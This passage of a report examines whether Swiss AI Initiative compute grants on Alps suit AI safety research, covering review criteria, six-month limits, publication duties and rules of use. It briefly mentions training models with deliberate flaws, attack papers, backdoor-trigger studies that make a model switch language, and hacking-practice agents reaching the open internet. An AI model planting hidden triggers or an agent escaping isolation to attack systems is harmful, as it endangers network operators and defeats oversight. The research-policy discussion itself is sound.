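The calls do not put safety at an obvious disadvantage. The EPFL AI Center lists it, along with scalability and efficiency, among the core capabilities that a project can advance. The calls do favour products, but indirectly. In the first call, reviewers gave credit for plans to pass technology on to others and for the models and data a team would release. A team that shows a popular safeguard doesn't work may have neither a product nor an industry partner, even if the finding matters more than another model would.

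Safety research also competes with applied projects for the same computing hours. Swissinfo reports that the Initiative's focus would shift partly in 2026 to specialised models built on Apertus, especially in medicine, and that Lausanne University Hospital planned to test one in its emergency room. The medical technology company Neurosoft Bioelectronics also won time on Alps, according to GGBA's *Western Switzerland steps up support for AI-driven innovation*.

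For small projects, the Initiative asks existing grant holders to review one another's two-page proposals. The Initiative's *Swiss AI Members* lists more than 110 grant holders, mostly in fields such as medicine, robotics and physics. A reviewer from one of these fields might not understand why a team wants to train a model with a deliberate flaw, though a clear proposal could prevent this. This is conjecture, because the Initiative doesn't publish its reviews.

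#### Six months is short for preparation

The training takes much less time than the six months that a small Swiss grant or a EuroHPC AI for Science award lasts. One of Minder and colleagues' larger models would take less than three days to train on 128 GPUs at the speed of the Apertus run.

Most of the work is preparing the data and testing the results. Before training, Minder and colleagues compared comments written by several language models, had people review samples, and adjusted the instructions for each model. A group that starts this after its grant begins could use up half its time before the first training run. No published figures show how often safety projects run out of time, so the six-month limit is a plausible but unproven obstacle. Groups can avoid much of this delay by preparing the data on smaller machines before the grant begins.

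#### Openness and rules of use

The duty to publish has not kept attack research off Alps, although it looks like a serious obstacle to research on dangerous models. Staab's three papers and *All-in-One* all describe attacks. Researchers can also demonstrate a method on a harmless example and publish that. The *LLM Forensics* team studied triggers that only make a model change language, and released its tools under a licence that forbids using them to build models with harmful hidden behaviour. The licence will not stop criminals, but the released material is of little use to them.

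The duty could still discourage work whose data or finished model is hazardous, such as experiments on biological weapons. Researchers would want to withhold almost everything from such work, leaving reviewers little to credit as open science. There appears to be no published case of a team giving up a proposal for this reason.

Rules of use are even harder to assess. The Initiative supported research on child abuse material, so a sensitive subject does not rule out a project. Experiments with autonomous agents might cause more difficulty. The Apertus team alarmed internet providers just by requesting robots.txt files, and an agent that practises hacking could do much worse if it reached the open internet. A team planning such tests should agree with the centre in advance on how to isolate the agents.
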